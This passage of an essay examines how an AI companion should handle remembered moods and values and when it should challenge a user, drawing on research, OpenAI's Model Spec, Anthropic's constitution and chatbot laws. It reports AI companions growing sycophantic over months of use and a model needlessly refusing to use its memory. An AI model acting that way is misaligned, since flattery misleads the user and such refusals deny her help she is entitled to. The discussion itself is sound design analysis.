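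The companion should be more careful with what Ruth said on bad evenings. If she once wrote at two in the morning that her husband never supports her, that is poor evidence about her marriage and an unkind thing to quote back. One of Guo and colleagues' participants thought a temporary mood was worth remembering for a week at most. Another objected to a companion that treated her as introverted everywhere because of what it had seen in some situations. Challenging Ruth with "You always rush into things" would make the same mistake of generalizing from some situations to all.

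Guo and colleagues tested their instructions on 80 invented situations with five models. Two other models compared unlabelled pairs of answers, one written with the instructions and one without, and chose the answer written with them more often, by a net 15 and 23 percentage points. The benefit was unclear for GPT and Claude, and no users took part, so this is weak evidence that people would like the answers.

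In one failure, a user couldn't sleep because of "that thing", and the model had a record of two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. The instructions allow a model to name the likely causes, but this one said it couldn't guess which one the user meant and asked for an explanation. The ordinary answer mentioned both and was more helpful. A companion that is too reluctant to use its memory could fail Ruth in the same way, by asking vaguely whether she has any concerns about her friend.

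### The values Ruth had in January

A companion can also remember what Ruth cares about, but that may change. Suppose she told it in January that she never wanted to gamble with money, because her father had lost his shop and the family had moved three times. In August she says she has been careful all her life and is tired of it. If the companion appeals to what she said in January, it may be helping her keep to her values or holding her to ones she has outgrown.

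Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. He imagines an adviser that models both the user as she is now and the person she wants to become, and gives advice that moves her closer to being that person. An adviser that "drops anchor" preserves the values the user started with, while one that "chases the horizon" adjusts to whatever she currently says.

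Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her meat. The adviser reminds her of the person she wanted to be, and she replies that she doesn't recognise those values as hers. He sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the old values and be denying it because the meat smells good.

If Ruth is honest and knows herself well, her wording can show whether the adviser made a mistake or she has changed. "I never thought that" points to a mistake, and "I no longer think that" points to a change. But someone making excuses can say either. Ruth can sincerely decide that security matters less to her, or she can decide it only for the afternoon because she wants the restaurant.

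Lang borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weak will, in which a person has a dominant view that she endorses on reflection and a subordinate one that sometimes moves her to act. He thinks the adviser should support the dominant view by default but let the user challenge it, since the subordinate view may be the beginning of a better one. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that held him to his dominant view would have had him return Jim to slavery.

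Neither fixed policy is adequate, so Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. Each has to explain their doubts, and the adviser can't veto anything. The adviser may ask for more justification for a sudden, large and poorly explained change of values than for a small, well-explained one.

This is a sensible guide to when the companion should ask another question. It is less attractive if Ruth has to satisfy the companion before it will accept her own account of what she values. She may have changed for reasons she doesn't want to share with software. Lang's adviser refuses to revise its model of her without some supporting argument, and a companion that did the same could keep advising her based on her January views after she had stopped holding them.

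The higher burden for sudden changes also misses the kind of change a companion is most likely to cause. Eight months of sympathetic remarks about how cautious and undervalued Ruth is could change her a little at a time, without any step looking abrupt. Lang himself notes that values can shift too gradually for anyone to notice until a conflict exposes the change. A companion worried about its own influence should consider how much Ruth has changed between January and August, as well as how quickly.

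The companion could remind Ruth of both statements: "In January you said you never wanted to gamble with money. Now you say you're tired of being careful. Has something changed?" This doesn't assume that either statement reflects what she really wants. The companion should quote her exact words if it can, because memory systems sometimes record a passing opinion as a settled fact.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

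The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, takes a similar approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Ruth's request is such a case, since she asked for help with wording and gave no instructions about doubts. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

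Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to challenging users. The passage says that if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

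On that reading, Ruth's companion should bring up the café and then, if she still wants to invest, help her write an honest message to her friend. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people would be glad of the warning and can still send the email tomorrow. Ruth's is harder because she may lose the restaurant by waiting.

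The Spec also has a new section on memory, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes. Several of its rules would protect a long-standing user from a companion that had become reluctant to challenge them. A model shouldn't turn a one-time request into a permanent preference, so if Ruth asks it to go easy on her after a terrible day, it shouldn't do so for the rest of the year. An inferred preference also may not override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If she asked in January to be told whenever she was being stupid with money, the companion can't stop telling her because she has seemed touchy since.

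Another rule is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This standard is demanding, and the models that found fault with fewer of the Reddit stories when given a user's profile would have failed it badly.

The Spec also distinguishes between what belongs in a private answer and what belongs in a message to someone else. In its example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model mustn't reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Ruth's companion should likewise raise its worries about the café in its answer to her and leave them out of the message to her friend.

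These rules describe how models should behave, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models don't yet fully follow them. OpenAI measured compliance with earlier versions of the rules at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall rates don't show how often a model speaks up when it should, or whether it does so less after months of use.

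Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, relies less on rules than the Spec does. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic. This comes close to keeping Claude's readiness to challenge constant while letting its manner change. Claude may choose its words kindly, but it shouldn't leave Ruth with a false impression of the restaurant in order to be kind.

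The constitution also allows for people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to. With Ruth, Claude would do better to ask whether her husband has seen the budget than to offer to go through it with her every night.

### Reminders on a timer

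Legislators have mostly avoided saying when a companion should disagree. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion services to tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, at least once every three hours of continuous use. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction that the companion isn't human, though this opening notice isn't required more than once a day. The notice must be repeated every three hours if the interaction continues. Both laws also require companies to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide.

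Fixed reminders are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether one appeared after three hours, but would struggle to decide whether a companion had good enough grounds to question a user's choice of restaurant. The reminders also apply to everyone the law covers, so a company can't switch them off for users who find them annoying.

But a timer measures the length of one session, and Ruth has many short ones with her companion. If she talks to it for half an hour every night, she will have spent about 120 hours with it in eight months without ever reaching the three-hour mark. In New York she would see the opening notice each day, but she already knows what it says. Neither reminder would mention that the companion had become more agreeable or that she had stopped talking to her sister about money.

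Anthropic came closer to changing Claude's readiness to challenge users in 2025, when it began adding instructions to long conversations. Fitzgerald quotes parts of them in *The Long Conversation Problem*. Anthropic told Claude not to open its answers by praising the user's question or idea, to evaluate theories critically, and to point out errors and missing evidence. It also told Claude to avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality.

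Some users could read these instructions in the record of Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald describes people who felt watched and judged when a friendly collaborator suddenly turned critical. He quotes one unnamed person whose recent conversations, once long enough, had all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. Fitzgerald compares reading the instructions to hearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly to the customer at table seven, who has been there too long.

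Fitzgerald's article attacks the feature and isn't evidence of how many people shared this reaction. He also reads more into the reminder than the quoted parts contain. He thinks it implies that long conversations are inherently suspicious, but the passages on praise and evidence would be reasonable instructions for the first message too. According to Anthropic's published instructions for later Claude models, the reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. On that account, the company was trying to keep Claude's readiness to challenge users constant, but users experienced a sudden increase.

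That is a likely problem for any late correction. If Claude had become more agreeable over fifty messages, people would have seen the agreeable version as normal and the original standard as hostile. Ruth could react the same way if her companion's designers noticed the drift in month 8 and fixed it overnight. Smaller corrections from the start would give her less to get used to and then lose.

Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to do this kind of work where users can't see it, but he also asks for clear explanations, consent and a way to opt out. These demands conflict. Hiding the instructions would have spared users the unpleasantness of reading them, but Claude would have become just as critical and users would have had no idea why. A company could instead explain the standard before anyone starts a long conversation. A user whose theory Claude questions late in the conversation would then already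 know that Claude would have questioned it earlier too.
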